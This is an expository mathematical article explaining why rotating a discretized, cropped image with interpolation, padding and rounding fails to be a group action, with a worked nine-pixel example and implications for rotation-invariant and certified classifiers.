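# Why rotating a discretized, cropped image is not a true group action

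## Rotation as a symmetry, and rotation as software performs it

Image rotation turns a picture about a point, usually its centre, by a chosen angle. In geometry, rotation is a symmetry of the plane. Turning by 20 degrees and then by 30 is the same as turning by 50, and a turn of −20 degrees undoes a turn of 20. Because of these properties, rotations form a group that acts on pictures. A computer, however, stores a picture as a finite array of numbers, with one number per pixel, or three for a colour image. To rotate the array, a program has to estimate brightness between pixels, drop whatever leaves the frame and fill in areas the original picture does not cover. The output looks like a rotated picture, but for most angles the program's operation is not part of a group action.

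The difference matters most in machine learning, where engineers want networks that stay correct when the image is rotated, and sometimes want a proof that they do. For example, in *Certified geometric robustness*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) aim to verify networks that detect the runway while an aircraft lands.

### Groups and group actions

A group is a set with an operation that combines any two of its elements into an element of the set. The operation must be associative, so that (gh)k = g(hk). The set must contain an identity element e, with eg = ge = g, and an inverse g⁻¹ for every g, with g⁻¹g = gg⁻¹ = e. Rotations of the plane about a fixed point form a group. Combining two rotations adds their angles modulo 360 degrees, the identity is the rotation by 0 degrees, and the inverse of a rotation by θ is the rotation by −θ. The rotations by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees form a smaller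 group, called C4, because the sum of any two of these angles, modulo 360, is again one of the four.

A group action connects a group to the things it transforms. It is a rule that assigns to each group element g a map T_g from a set X to itself, under two conditions:

1. T_e x = x for every x in X: the identity does nothing.
2. T_g(T_h x) = T_{gh} x for all g, h and x: applying two elements in turn equals applying their product.

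*Artificial Intelligence for Science in Quantum, Atomistic, and Continuum Systems* (2023) uses the second condition to motivate the whole definition. *Learning to Convolve* (Diaconu and Worrall, 2019) also requires every map to have an inverse, but this already follows from the two conditions above. Applying T_g and then T_{g⁻¹} to x gives T_{g⁻¹g} x = T_e x by condition 2, and this equals x by condition 1. The same argument works in the other order.

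So every T_g is a bijection. *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* (Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Bronstein, 2025) defines a bijection as a map that is both injective (different inputs give different outputs) and surjective (every element of the target set is the output of some input). A rule that sends two different pictures to the same picture at even one angle is therefore not a group action. Condition 1 is also needed, because a rule that turns every picture black at every angle satisfies condition 2.

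### Ideal rotation

Take a picture to be a function f that gives a brightness f(p) at every point p of the whole plane. It has no grid and no frame. Write R_θ for the counter-clockwise turn of points about the origin,

R_θ(u, v) = (u cos θ − v sin θ, u sin θ + v cos θ),

and use the same symbol for the turn of a picture:

(R_θ f)(p) = f(R_{−θ} p).

The minus sign is there because the rotated image's brightness at p comes from the point that the rotation moved to p, and we find that point by rotating p backwards.

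Condition 1 holds at once, since R_0 leaves every point where it is. For condition 2, rotate f by β and the result by α, and unpack the definition one rotation at a time, as Diaconu and Worrall do for a general rotation matrix:

(R_α(R_β f))(p) = (R_β f)(R_{−α} p) = f(R_{−β} R_{−α} p) = f(R_{−(α+β)} p) = (R_{α+β} f)(p).

Ideal rotation is therefore a group action, so rotating a picture by θ and then by −θ restores every detail of the original. It is also linear, meaning that rotating a weighted sum of two pictures gives the same weighted sum of the rotated pictures. *Geometric Deep Learning* (2021) notes that every action that moves the points of a domain in this way is linear.

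The proof requires f(R_{−θ} p) to be defined for every p and every θ, but on a stored image it usually is not. In Diaconu and Worrall's example, a 45-degree rotation sends grid points to places off the grid, where the array holds no value. In *Lie Group Algebra Convolutional Filters*, Kumar, Parada-Mayorga and Ribeiro (2023) describe the usual remedy as a sequence of three maps. The first extends the array to a picture on the plane, for example by giving each pixel a square of constant brightness. The second applies the ideal rotation, which is the group action just described. The third converts the result back into a form that an array can hold. The extension loses no information, but the third map is not injective, so different pictures on the plane can produce the same array.

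### Pixel-level rotation, step by step

Software merges these maps into one pass over the output image. *Geometric Image Transformations*, the manual for the computer-vision library OpenCV, explains that the library's functions work in reverse, computing the position of a "donor" in the input for each output pixel. Mapping each input pixel forward instead would leave some output positions with no value and give others two.

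The first step is to find the donor's coordinates. Let the input x have H rows and W columns, with row i and column j counted from zero. Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, measure positions from the centre of the array,

u = j − (W−1)/2, v = (H−1)/2 − i,

and turn them backwards by θ:

u′ = u cos θ + v sin θ, v′ = v cos θ − u sin θ.

In array indices, the donor is at row r = (H−1)/2 − v′ and column c = u′ + (W−1)/2. These values are rarely whole numbers. When a program rotates a 5×5 image by 30 degrees, the donor for the output pixel in row 0, column 3 is at row 0.768, column 3.866.

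Interpolation then supplies a value for that position. Nearest-neighbour interpolation, which *Spatial Transformer Networks* (2015) writes with a rounding function, copies the closest pixel:

y(i, j) = x(⌊r + ½⌋, ⌊c + ½⌋),

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Bilinear interpolation averages the four pixels around the donor position. With r₀ = ⌊r⌋, c₀ = ⌊c⌋, and the fractional parts a = r − r₀ and b = c − c₀, the formula, which *TSS* (2020) gives in an equivalent form, is

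y(i, j) = (1−a)(1−b) x(r₀, c₀) + (1−a) b x(r₀, c₀+1) + a (1−b) x(r₀+1, c₀) + a b x(r₀+1, c₀+1).

Suppose the four pixels in the example hold 40 and 200 in the upper row and 90 and 110 in the lower. Nearest-neighbour interpolation copies the 110. Bilinear interpolation weights the four values by 0.031, 0.201, 0.103 and 0.665, which gives 123.85.

The default interpolation method depends on the library. The *rotate* function in PyTorch, a machine-learning toolkit, defaults to nearest-neighbour. SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, has an equivalent function that defaults to cubic splines, which fit smooth curves through a larger neighbourhood. "Rotate by 30 degrees" therefore does not fully specify an operation on arrays.

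Some donors fall outside the input. In the 5×5 example the output pixel in row 0, column 4 has its donor at column 4.73, beyond the last column, which is number 4. A padding rule has to provide the value. The SciPy manual illustrates the options on a row of four pixels, a b c d:

| Padding rule | Left of the frame | Stored row | Right of the frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant value k | k k k k | a b c d | k k k k |
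| Repeated edge | a a a a | a b c d | d d d d |
| Mirror image | d c b a | a b c d | d c b a |
| Wrap-around | a b c d | a b c d | a b c d |

Black, the constant 0, is a common choice in experiments on classifiers, including those in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019). There are two conventions for applying it. *TSS* assigns 0 to every position outside the frame. Yang and colleagues write bilinear interpolation as a sum over all stored pixels, with weights that fall to zero one pixel away, so the image fades out over the width of a pixel. If the nearby edge pixels hold 100, the donor at column 4.73 yields 0 under the first convention and about 27 under the second. SciPy offers both as separate modes. OpenCV also has an option that leaves such output pixels unmodified, so they keep whatever values the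 output array already held.

Cropping needs no separate operation because the program only computes output pixels inside the frame. When SciPy rotates a 512×512 image by 45 degrees, it needs a 724×724 array to hold the whole result. If the user asks for the original size, the corners are cut off. PyTorch keeps the original size by default. A classifier with a fixed input size needs either the cropped image or the full rotated image rescaled to fit, which requires resampling again.

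The last step is rounding. OpenCV, and SciPy by default, return an array of the same data type as the input. An ordinary 8-bit image holds whole numbers from 0 to 255, so the 123.85 above becomes 124. Bilinear averages of such numbers always stay within this range. Bicubic interpolation can overshoot it in both directions, according to the manual page for PyTorch's *torch.nn.functional.grid_sample*, and the user then has to clamp the values by replacing anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 255 with 255.

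### Which steps are linear

For a fixed angle, every step before the rounding is linear. Yang and colleagues use the fact that the donor coordinates and interpolation weights depend only on the transformation and the image size, not on the pixel values. If the N = H × W pixels are written as a column vector x, then interpolation, cropping and black padding together multiply x by a matrix, giving y = A_θ x. Each row of A_θ has at most four non-zero entries under bilinear interpolation and at most one under nearest-neighbour. For a 32×32 image, the matrix has just over a million entries, at most 4,096 of them non-zero. Kumar and colleagues recommend computing such matrices once, in advance, for this reason.

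Repeated-edge, mirror and wrap-around padding keep the rotation linear, since they only reuse stored pixels. Padding with a constant other than black makes it affine (linear plus a fixed term). Rounding and clamping are not linear. For example, two contributions of 0.4 each round to 0, but their sum, 0.8, rounds to 1.

The output is still not linear in the angle. The sampled positions depend on the angle's sine and cosine, and the interpolation weights depend on those positions. With nearest-neighbour interpolation, output values jump whenever the position sampled in the source image crosses the midline between two pixels. Cohen and colleagues consider the exact set of images produced by a range of angles intractable to compute, so they work with a set that contains it.

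For the linear part, a group action requires that A_0 be the identity matrix and that A_α A_β equal A_{α+β}. The first condition holds because each pixel is its own donor at angle 0. The second fails for general angles, as a nine-pixel image shows.

### Why right-angle rotations are exact

For a square image of n×n pixels and θ = 90 degrees, the cosine is 0 and the sine is 1, so the donor of (u, v) lies at (v, −u). Both u and v run through the same list of values, from −(n−1)/2 to (n−1)/2 in steps of 1, and this list is symmetric about zero. Swapping the two coordinates and changing a sign therefore always leads to another pixel of the array. In terms of rows and columns,

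y(i, j) = x(j, n−1−i).

Rotating a square image by 90° in exact arithmetic puts every source point on a pixel inside the frame. One bilinear weight is 1 and the others are 0, and rounding changes nothing, so the matrix A_90 only permutes the pixels. Rotating twice gives y(i, j) = x(n−1−i, n−1−j), the half turn, and rotating four times returns the original. C4 therefore acts on square arrays as the definition requires, whichever interpolation and padding rules the software uses.

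However, the program must turn the image about its exact centre. If it counts pixels from zero but uses n/2 instead of (n−1)/2, the centre is half a pixel off along each axis, and a 90-degree turn takes a whole row of the output from outside the image. A quarter turn also changes an H×W image into a W×H one, so only the half turn fits a non-square frame exactly.

### Invariance and equivariance

Let F be a function on X, such as a neural network that takes images as input. F is invariant under a group action if F(T_g x) = F(x) for every g and x, so transforming the input leaves the output unchanged. For example, a classifier should be invariant under rotation if it is meant to give a cell under a microscope the same label in every orientation. F is equivariant if F(T_g x) = S_g F(x), where S is an action of the same group on the outputs, so the output changes predictably with the input. *Artificial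 Intelligence for Science in Quantum, Atomistic, and Continuum Systems* gives the example of a network that predicts a molecule's magnetic moment, which is an arrow in space. When the molecule turns, the predicted arrow should turn with it. Invariance is the special case in which every S_g leaves the outputs unchanged.

Both definitions require a group action on the inputs. C4, the group of rotations by multiples of 90°, acts on square arrays. For other angles, a claim of rotation invariance is incomplete unless it specifies whether T_g is ideal rotation or a particular pixel-level rotation with its interpolation, padding and frame.

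If a proof that a classifier is safe under rotation relies on R_α R_β = R_{α+β}, it applies to ideal rotation, but the classifier receives images produced by pixel-level rotation. The basic theorem in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) requires transformations that compose. Rotation followed by interpolation does not compose this way, so the proof has to account for the interpolation error separately.

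## A nine-pixel example: composing, undoing and repeating a rotation

A 3×3 image is small enough to rotate by hand. Its pixels are at the points (u, v), where u and v are −1, 0 or 1, with u pointing right and v pointing up. The four pixels next to the centre are the edge pixels, and the other four are the corner pixels. The image x has the value 1 at (1, 0), just right of the centre, and 0 everywhere else. The program rotates it counter-clockwise by 45 degrees with bilinear interpolation and black padding, for now without rounding.

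### One turn by 45 degrees

Cohen and colleagues write the bilinear weight of a stored pixel (k, l), for a donor at (u′, v′), as

max(0, 1 − |u′ − k|) · max(0, 1 − |v′ − l|).

With these weights, a donor just outside the frame still gets part of its value from the outermost pixels and the rest from the black surrounding them. The sine and cosine of 45 degrees are both about 0.707, so the donor of (u, v) is at (0.707(u + v), 0.707(v − u)).

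| Output pixel | Donor | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 1 on (0, 0) |
| (1, 0) | (0.707, −0.707) | 0.5 on (1, −1); 0.207 on (1, 0); 0.207 on (0, −1); 0.086 on (0, 0) |
| (0, 1) | (0.707, 0.707) | 0.5 on (1, 1); 0.207 on (1, 0); 0.207 on (0, 1); 0.086 on (0, 0) |
| (1, 1) | (1.414, 0) | 0.586 on (1, 0); 0.414 on black |

The other five rows follow by quarter turns. Only (1, 0) is non-zero in x, so each output value is the weight on that pixel. The turned image, y, has 2 − √2 ≈ 0.586 at (1, 1) and (√2 − 1)/2 ≈ 0.207 at each of (1, 0) and (0, 1).

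### A second turn, and a turn back

Now turn y by another 45 degrees. The row for (0, 1) gives

0.5 × 0.586 + 0.207 × 0.207 + 0.207 × 0.207 = 0.379.

A single 90-degree turn of x puts exactly 1 at that pixel and 0 elsewhere. Two 45-degree turns also put 0.121 at each of (1, 1) and (−1, 1), and 0.043 at each of (1, 0) and (−1, 0). After the two turns, the nine values add up to 0.707, down from 1 in y. The missing 0.293 is half the value of y's corner pixel, because only one output pixel uses that corner, with weight 0.5.

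The composition error is the difference between the two results. Its Euclidean length is 0.647, for an image of length 1. The rotation certificates in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* rely on a bound on this length.

Turning y back by 45 degrees does not restore x either. Pixel (1, 0) now takes its value from (0.707, 0.707), with the same four weights as before, and gets 0.379 instead of 1. This matches the earlier figure because quarter turns are exact, so a turn by −45 degrees equals a turn by 45 degrees followed by a quarter turn back.

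Rotating y by any other angle would not recover the original either. Bilinear weights are never negative and never add up to more than 1, so no rotation of y can contain a value above y's maximum, 0.586. This matters for security. As *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* points out, proving that a classifier gives the same answer on all further rotations of a received image does not prove that it gives that answer on the original.

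One might expect the problem to vanish for small angles, but it only shrinks in proportion to the angle. Bounja and Sakat (2026), in *Tangent incompleteness under coupled image transformations*, give the reason. Suppose the sampled position moves by t pixels along one axis, away from a pixel with value x₀ whose neighbours on that axis have values x₋ and x₊. For |t| < 1, the sampled value changes by exactly

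t (x₊ − x₋)/2 + |t| (x₊ − 2x₀ + x₋)/2.

The second term has the same sign for turns in either direction. For a lone bright pixel with value 1 it equals −|t|, so a small turn either way dims the pixel, and the turn back dims it again. Turning x by 1 degree and back leaves 0.965 at (1, 0), and turning it by a tenth of a degree and back leaves 0.9965. The loss per degree hardly changes, so dividing a rotation into smaller steps does not prevent the loss. In this example it increases the loss. As the steps of a quarter turn get smaller, the value at (0, 1) tends to about 0.162, less than half of what two 45-degree turns leave.

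### Three different failures

Discussions of interpolation often run three statements together:

- **Composition fails:** two turns in succession do not equal one turn by the summed angle.
- **The opposite turn is not the inverse:** turning by θ and then by −θ does not restore the image.
- **Information is lost:** two different images have the same rotated version, so no procedure of any kind can restore both.

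If a turn loses information, the opposite turn cannot be its inverse. If the opposite turn is not its inverse, composition fails for the pair θ and −θ, because together they should equal a turn by 0 degrees, which changes nothing. Neither implication holds in reverse.

The 45-degree turn has the first two defects but not the third. Its 9×9 matrix has determinant −0.0074, which is small but not zero, and the table of weights shows how to recover x from y. The centre pixel is unchanged. Each corner of y is 0.586 times one edge pixel of x, so

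x(1, 0) = 1.707 y(1, 1),

and similarly for the other edge pixels. Once these are known, the row for (1, 0) can be solved for the corner it uses:

x(1, −1) = 2 y(1, 0) − 0.707 (y(1, 1) + y(1, −1)) − 0.172 y(0, 0).

With the values of y, the first formula gives 1.707 × 0.586 = 1 and the second gives 0.414 − 0.414 = 0. These are the original values, so no information has been lost. But the inverse has weights of 2 and −0.707, which bilinear interpolation never produces. It is a sharpening operation, not a pixel-level rotation by any angle.

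With nearest-neighbour interpolation on the same grid, the result depends on the angle. At 20 degrees, each rotated sampling point is still closest to its original pixel, so the image does not change. The opposite turn also changes nothing. Two 20-degree turns therefore leave the image unchanged, while one 40-degree turn moves all eight outer pixels one place round the ring. Composition fails even though the opposite turn exactly undoes each of these turns. At 27 degrees, the edge pixels stay where they are and each corner receives a copy of an edge pixel, so the original corner values are lost. At 45 degrees, the outer pixels again move one place round the ring, and two such turns equal a quarter turn.

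Some operations that lose information can still compose exactly. Shocher (2026), in *A Unified Theory of Image Scaling*, notes that halving an image twice with ordinary software generally gives a different result from reducing it to a quarter in one step. Shocher then derives scaling operators from the blur of a camera, and under stated conditions successive reductions with these operators compose exactly. Each reduction still discards fine detail that enlargement cannot restore. Rotations cannot both lose information and compose exactly, because every rotation has an opposite, and exact composition would require that opposite to restore the original image.

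Whether the 45-degree turn loses information also depends on the border rule. If donors outside the frame are set to 0, as in *TSS*, all four corners of the output are black. The matrix then has four rows of zeros, so the turn is no longer invertible. *TSS* also blackens every pixel outside a central disc, which on a 3×3 image leaves only the centre pixel. With that mask, even a turn by 0 degrees changes most images, so the rule violates the identity condition too.

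### What 8-bit rounding adds

Suppose the bright pixel has the value 255 and the program rounds after every turn. The first turn gives 149 at the corner (1, 1), rounded from 149.4, and 53 at the two edge pixels, rounded from 52.8. After the second turn, the pixel at (0, 1) has the value 96. Without the intermediate rounding, it would be 97. This difference of one grey level is negligible compared with the 158 levels that interpolation removes.

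Rounding has a more serious effect on invertibility. Take one image with the value 1 at (1, 0) and another with the value 2 there, both black elsewhere. The turn gives the first image 0.586 at the corner and 0.207 at two edge pixels, and gives the second 1.172 and 0.414 at the same pixels. After rounding, both have 1 at the corner and 0 everywhere else. The two images now have the same rotated version, so rounding loses information that the unrounded turn preserved.

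The formulas for the inverse still give a good approximation. Applied to the rounded values 149 and 53, and with their results rounded, they return 254 instead of 255 at (1, 0), and 1 instead of 0 at two corners. In general they magnify the rounding error by a factor of at most 3.6. Other inverses magnify it far more. Shocher tested an exact inverse for enlarging blurred images to twice their size, on five standard test images. The peak signal-to-noise ratio, which is higher when the result is closer to the original, fell from 32.60 decibels with unrounded inputs to 10.70 with 8-bit inputs. Ordinary bicubic enlargement scored 27.78. A damped version of the inverse, which doesn't undo the blur exactly, brought the ratio back up to 32.59.

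### Repeating the turn

Eight turns by 45 degrees should make a full circle. Without rounding, the bright pixel fares as follows:

| Number of turns | Total angle | Pixel where ideal rotation puts the 1 | Value there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90° | (0, 1) | 0.379 |
| 4 | 180° | (−1, 0) | 0.172 |
| 6 | 270° | (0, −1) | 0.087 |
| 8 | 360° | (1, 0) | 0.047 |

*Improving digital signal interpolation* (2011) compares interpolation methods by applying a cycle of rotations and zooms that should restore a test pattern, then examining the damage each method leaves. *A Modified Cross Correlation Algorithm for Reference-free Image Alignment of Non-Circular Projections* (2011), on electron microscopy, avoids this damage by keeping each original image and recording the transformation found so far, instead of storing the transformed image for the next round. Angles add exactly, so the recorded rotations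 can be combined without the error that comes from repeatedly rotating pixels.

If the turns continue without end, the image settles into a fixed pattern. Let the centre pixel have the value z. It never changes, because it is its own donor. In a pattern that the turn leaves alone, with the value e at every edge pixel and k at every corner, the table of weights requires

e = 0.5 k + 0.414 e + 0.086 z and k = 0.586 e.

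The solution is e = 0.293 z and k = 0.172 z. Every image with centre value z approaches this pattern. The difference between the image and the pattern is 0 at the centre. Each turn replaces the difference at an edge pixel with a weighted sum of outer differences, whose weights add up to 0.914, and the difference at a corner with 0.586 times a single outer difference. The largest difference therefore shrinks by at least 8.6 per cent with every turn, and in the long run by about 21 per cent. Since x has a black centre, its limit is a black image.

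The same happens with any fixed angle that is not a multiple of 90 degrees. Each edge pixel takes some of its value from the centre, and each corner takes some from the black surroundings, so the differences must shrink. The limit pattern depends only on the angle and the centre value.

### What an exactly invariant score can depend on

Let F be a score computed from the nine pixel values, such as one output of a neural network before it picks a label. Suppose F is continuous, meaning that we can keep the change in F as small as we like by making the changes to the pixels small enough. Suppose also that F is exactly invariant, so that F(A₄₅ x) = F(x) for every image x.

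Each turn leaves the score unchanged, so F has the same value on x and on the image after any number of turns. Those images approach the limit pattern, so by continuity F(x) equals the score of the limit pattern. That pattern depends only on the centre pixel z, so a score that is exactly invariant to the 45-degree turn on all images can depend only on that pixel. Conversely, any function of the centre pixel is invariant. Requiring invariance to further angles cannot allow any other scores.

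This collapse does not happen for ideal rotation, because the average brightness on a circle around the centre is continuous and exactly invariant, and different circles give different information. The argument works for the pixel-level turn because each turn blurs the image and lets brightness leave the frame, and a score that is unchanged by one turn must also be unchanged by a thousand.

Similar results exist for differential equations, where a first integral is a continuous function that stays constant along every trajectory. *Cooperative irreducible systems of ordinary differential equations with first integral* (2012) restates a 1985 theorem by Hirsch for one class of systems. If such a system has only countably many equilibria and its trajectories stay in compact regions, every first integral is constant on some open set. The nine-pixel turn has an equilibrium for each value of z,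 so the score can still vary with the centre pixel.

The argument assumes exact invariance. If each turn may change the score by up to ε, the changes can accumulate. Take two images with the same centre pixel and with values between 0 and 1. After 20 turns each, they differ by less than 0.01 at every pixel, so their original scores can differ by at most 40ε plus the effect of that remaining pixel difference. For a 3×3 image, this still restricts the score tightly when ε is small, but it leaves room for a useful score if a modest ε is acceptable.

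Repeated-edge padding changes the limit to a uniform image with the brightness of the centre, so the conclusion still holds. It does not hold for nearest-neighbour interpolation at 45 degrees, because the turn only moves the outer pixels round the ring, which makes the sum of their values an exactly invariant score.

Rounding also changes the result of repeated turns. If a black centre pixel is surrounded by eight pixels of value 1 on the 8-bit scale, a 45-degree turn gives 0.914 at the edge pixels and 0.586 at the corners, and both round back to 1. The image never fades to black, so an exactly invariant score may distinguish it from a black one. Repeated turns with rounding still bring every image to within three grey levels of the limit pattern reached without rounding.

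### Larger images

The simple proof that differences shrink does not work on a 5×5 grid, so larger grids need a separate check. On the 5×5 grid, the output pixel at (2, 0) takes its whole value from four pixels inside the frame, none of them the centre, so its weights on the outer pixels add up to 1.

For 45-degree turns with bilinear interpolation and black padding, another argument applies. After n turns, each output value is a weighted sum of original pixel values, and we can trace the weight back through the turns. Each step moves the weight from a pixel to its donor position, which is the same distance from the centre, and then divides it among the four grid points around that position. Dividing the weight keeps its average position the same but increases its average squared distance from the centre by a(1 − a) + b(1 − b), where a and b are the fractional parts of the donor position's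 coordinates.

On a grid with an odd number of pixels per side, the donor's coordinates are whole numbers divided by √2. For every pixel except the centre, at least one coordinate is therefore irrational, so the average squared distance increases. It cannot keep growing by at least some fixed amount inside a finite frame, so all the weight must end up either outside the frame, where it contributes black, or on the centre pixel. A continuous, exactly invariant score can again depend only on the centre.

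With an even number of pixels per side, as in a 32×32 image, the centre of rotation lies between four pixels and no pixel is its own donor. Every image then fades to black under repeated rotation, so a continuous, exactly invariant score must give every image the same value.

The fading can be very slow. If the fractional parts are spread evenly, the squared distance grows by about a third of a squared pixel width per turn, so a picture 225 pixels wide takes tens of thousands of turns to fade. The conclusion about exact invariance still holds, but approximately invariant scores are restricted far less than they are with nine pixels.

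### Hard labels and restricted sets of images

A classifier usually outputs a label, and labels are not continuous because a tiny change in the image can switch them, which leaves a narrow gap in the argument. If the classifier's scores are continuous and one label clearly scores highest on the limit pattern, that label also scores highest on all images close enough to it. By exact invariance, the original image must have the same label, so the label depends only on the centre pixel, as before. Other pixels can matter only if the limit pattern lies exactly on the boundary between two labels.

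Such classifiers do exist. On the 3×3 grid, define

S(x) = (sum of the edge pixels) + 0.636 (sum of the corner pixels) − 1.608 (centre pixel).

Each 45-degree turn multiplies S by 0.787, so for the image x, S goes from 1 to 0.787 to 0.619. Its sign never changes, so the label "S is positive" is exactly invariant, and it uses all nine pixels. S is 0 on every limit pattern, as the argument requires. But the weights depend on the angle. For 30-degree turns the corner weight would have to be 0.757, so this label is not invariant to both angles. *Invariants* (2024) has a simpler example of the same gap, an action on the plane whose only continuous invariants are constants. The function x/√(x² + y²) is invariant under that action but undefined at the origin.

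The other way to avoid this result is to require invariance for only some images. The proof follows one image through an endless series of turns and needs invariance at each of them. If the requirement covers only camera images turned once, it doesn't apply when the result is turned again, so the proof can't continue past the first turn. Even if the requirement covers every later turn, the proof fails if the set of images excludes the limit patterns. *Constants of Motion* (2021), a paper on optimization and game dynamics, proves that the update rules it studies have invariant functions that distinguish any two orbits once the fixed points are removed. A claim of exact invariance to pixel-level rotation can therefore be meaningful, provided it specifies which images and how many successive turns it covers.

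## Proofs about rotations that move whole pixels

Bilinear interpolation damages an image by averaging pixels. A rule that moves every pixel intact to a new position, as quarter turns do, avoids this damage. But for the group of all rotations, a short proof shows that such a rule is a group action only if it leaves every image unchanged. The same proof applies to every rule that turns 8-bit images into 8-bit images, with or without averaging.

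### Why the full rotation group cannot act on a finite set

Suppose a group action assigns to every angle θ a map T_θ on a finite set X. Each T_θ is then a permutation of X, meaning a bijection from X to itself. If X has n elements, its permutations form a group of size M = n!. By Lagrange's theorem, applying any one of them M times gives the identity.

Now take any angle θ and divide it by M. Turning M times by θ/M is the same as turning once by θ, so the second condition for a group action gives

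T_θ = (T_{θ/M})^M = identity.

Every rotation therefore fixes every element of X. The only property of rotations this proof uses is that any angle can be divided by any positive whole number. Mathematicians call a commutative group with this property divisible, and the entry *divisible group* in nLab, an online mathematics reference, lists the circle group (the group of angles) as an example.

Let X first be the set of pixel positions. The nine positions in a 3×3 image can be permuted in 362,880 ways. A 90-degree turn equals 362,880 successive turns of about 0.00025 degrees each. Whatever permutation the rule assigns to that smaller turn, repeating it 362,880 times brings every pixel back to its starting place.

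Now let X be the set of all 8-bit images of a given size. For grey 32×32 images, X has 256¹⁰²⁴ elements, and M is the factorial of that number. M is still finite, so the proof works. The proof does not depend on how the program computes its output, so it applies to every interpolation method, padding rule and trained neural network. The only action of the full rotation group on 8-bit images is therefore the trivial one, which leaves every image unchanged. Every classifier is invariant under that action, so we can learn nothing about real rotation from a theorem that assumes the rotation group acts on 8-bit images.

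There are infinitely many arrays of real numbers, and some linear rotations of these arrays compose exactly. A computer can only approximate those rotations because it stores the values as floating-point numbers, of which there are finitely many.

An infinite pixel grid doesn't solve the problem in practice either. Suppose a group action of the rotations keeps each pixel within some fixed distance of the centre, whatever the angle. Each pixel can then reach only finitely many positions, and the action permutes them. The full group of rotations can act on a finite set only by leaving every element in place, so no pixel ever moves.

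Nearest-neighbour rotation leads to the same conflict in larger images as it did with nine pixels. Turning a 201×201 image by a quarter of a degree 360 times leaves it unchanged, even though the turns add up to 90 degrees.

### Finite groups of rotations

The proof does not apply to C4 because a 90-degree rotation cannot be halved within the group. Only rotations by 45 and 225 degrees give a 90-degree turn when applied twice, and neither belongs to C4.

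Larger finite groups can act on pixel positions too. On a 3×3 grid, the eight rotations by multiples of 45 degrees act by moving the outer pixels one place round the ring for every 45 degrees. Actions of all whole-degree rotations also exist, but they send some pixels far from where the rotations should put them, so it doesn't help that software accepts only finitely many angles.

Repeated one-degree turns move the pixel at (4, 0) through a cycle of L positions, where L divides 360. If L is less than 360, the pixel returns to (4, 0) every L degrees. At least one return happens between 120 and 240 degrees, when the pixel should be at least 6.9 pixels away. If L is 360, the pixel occupies 360 different positions. Only 357 grid points lie less than 10.77 pixels from the centre, so at some angle the pixel is at least that far out, although it should stay at distance 4. Either way, the error reaches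 at least 6.7 pixels.

Rounding a rotated position to the nearest grid point moves it by at most √2/2, or about 0.71 pixels, as Nouvel and Rémila note in *Incremental and Transitive Discrete Rotations*. But applying two rounded rotations in a row does not generally give the same result as one rounded rotation by the total angle. They recount the story of a fixed-precision solar-system simulation in which the rounding error from composing rotations led to a prediction that the Earth and the Sun would collide in less than ten years.

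Their own remedy is to store the picture together with a map of where each pixel has moved. Their algorithm reads the accumulated angle off this map and continues from there. Turning by β and then by α then equals one turn by α + β + ε, where the discrepancy ε depends on the two angles. Some discrepancy must remain because a finite picture has only finitely many of these maps, so pictures stored with their maps still form a finite set and the finite-set proof still applies.

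### When rounding loses no pixels

A digitized rotation moves each grid point p to the grid point nearest to R_θ p. Mathematicians usually study it on the infinite grid, which has no frame and needs no padding. Some target points may receive no pixel and others may receive two, but no point receives more than two. Two pixels can land on the same point only if they were direct neighbours.

In *Characterization of Bijective Discretized Rotations*, Nouvel and Rémila (2004) proved exactly when neither defect occurs. For angles between 0 and 45 degrees, the digitized rotation is bijective if and only if there is a positive integer k with

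{cos θ, sin θ} = {(2k+1)/(2k²+2k+1), (2k²+2k)/(2k²+2k+1)}.

The case k = 1 gives the angle of the right triangle with sides 3, 4 and 5.

| k | cos θ | sin θ | θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4/5 | 3/5 | 36.87° |
| 2 | 12/13 | 5/13 | 22.62° |
| 3 | 24/25 | 7/25 | 16.26° |
| 4 | 40/41 | 9/41 | 12.68° |

Swapping sine and cosine gives the matching angles above 45 degrees, such as 53.13 degrees for k = 1. Roussillon and Coeurjolly (2016) later gave a simpler proof in *Characterization of bijective discretized rotations by Gaussian integers*.

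*Bijective rigid motions of the 2D Cartesian grid* (Pluta, Romon and colleagues, 2016) explains the condition through remainders. A pixel's remainder is its exact rotated position minus the grid point where it lands. A neighbour of that grid point stays empty exactly when the remainder falls into one of four square zones, each with side cos θ + sin θ − 1. If the sine or the cosine is irrational, the remainders come arbitrarily close to every possible offset, so some fall into a zone.

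If the cosine and sine are both rational, they have the form (p² − q²)/c and 2pq/c, where c = p² + q² and p − q is odd. Only c different remainders then occur, and they form a tilted square lattice. Each lattice square spans (p + q)/c along either axis, while the zones have side 2q(p − q)/c. When p = q + 1, the zone's side is 2q/c and the span is (2q + 1)/c, so the zone just fits between the remainders. When p − q is 3 or more, the zone is wider than the span and must contain a remainder. The bijective angles are therefore those with p = q + 1, and q is the k in Nouvel and Rémila's formula.

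These angles are closely spaced only near multiples of 90 degrees. There are none between 36.87 and 53.13 degrees, so the closest bijective substitute for a 45-degree turn is off by 8.13 degrees. That error puts a pixel 100 pixels from the centre about 14 pixels away from where it should be.

Other grids have different exceptional angles. A hexagonal grid maps exactly onto itself when rotated by multiples of 60 degrees. In *Characterization of bijective digitized rotations on the hexagonal grid*, Pluta, Roussillon and colleagues find two families of bijective angles for this grid, compared with one for the square grid. As on the square grid, these angles are not dense.

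On a finite image the requirement is weaker, because only pixels within the image must avoid colliding. In a 201×201 image, rotating by any angle within 0.04 degrees of 36.87 degrees and then rounding sends every pixel to the same place as the 3-4-5 turn, so no pixels are lost. Pluta, Romon and colleagues give algorithms that check any finite set of pixels for collisions.

### Bijective turns that do not compose

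A digitized rotation that loses no pixels can still fail to compose. Take the 3-4-5 turn with cosine 3/5 and sine 4/5, which is 53.13 degrees, and apply it twice to the pixel at (3, 0):

- The first turn gives (1.8, 2.4), which rounds to (2, 2).
- The second turn takes (2, 2) to (−0.4, 2.8), which rounds to (0, 3).

A single turn by twice the angle has cosine −7/25 and sine 24/25. It takes (3, 0) to (−0.84, 2.88), which rounds to (−1, 3). This double turn is also bijective, because it is a quarter turn followed by the k = 3 turn from the table. So composition fails even though each map is a permutation of the grid.

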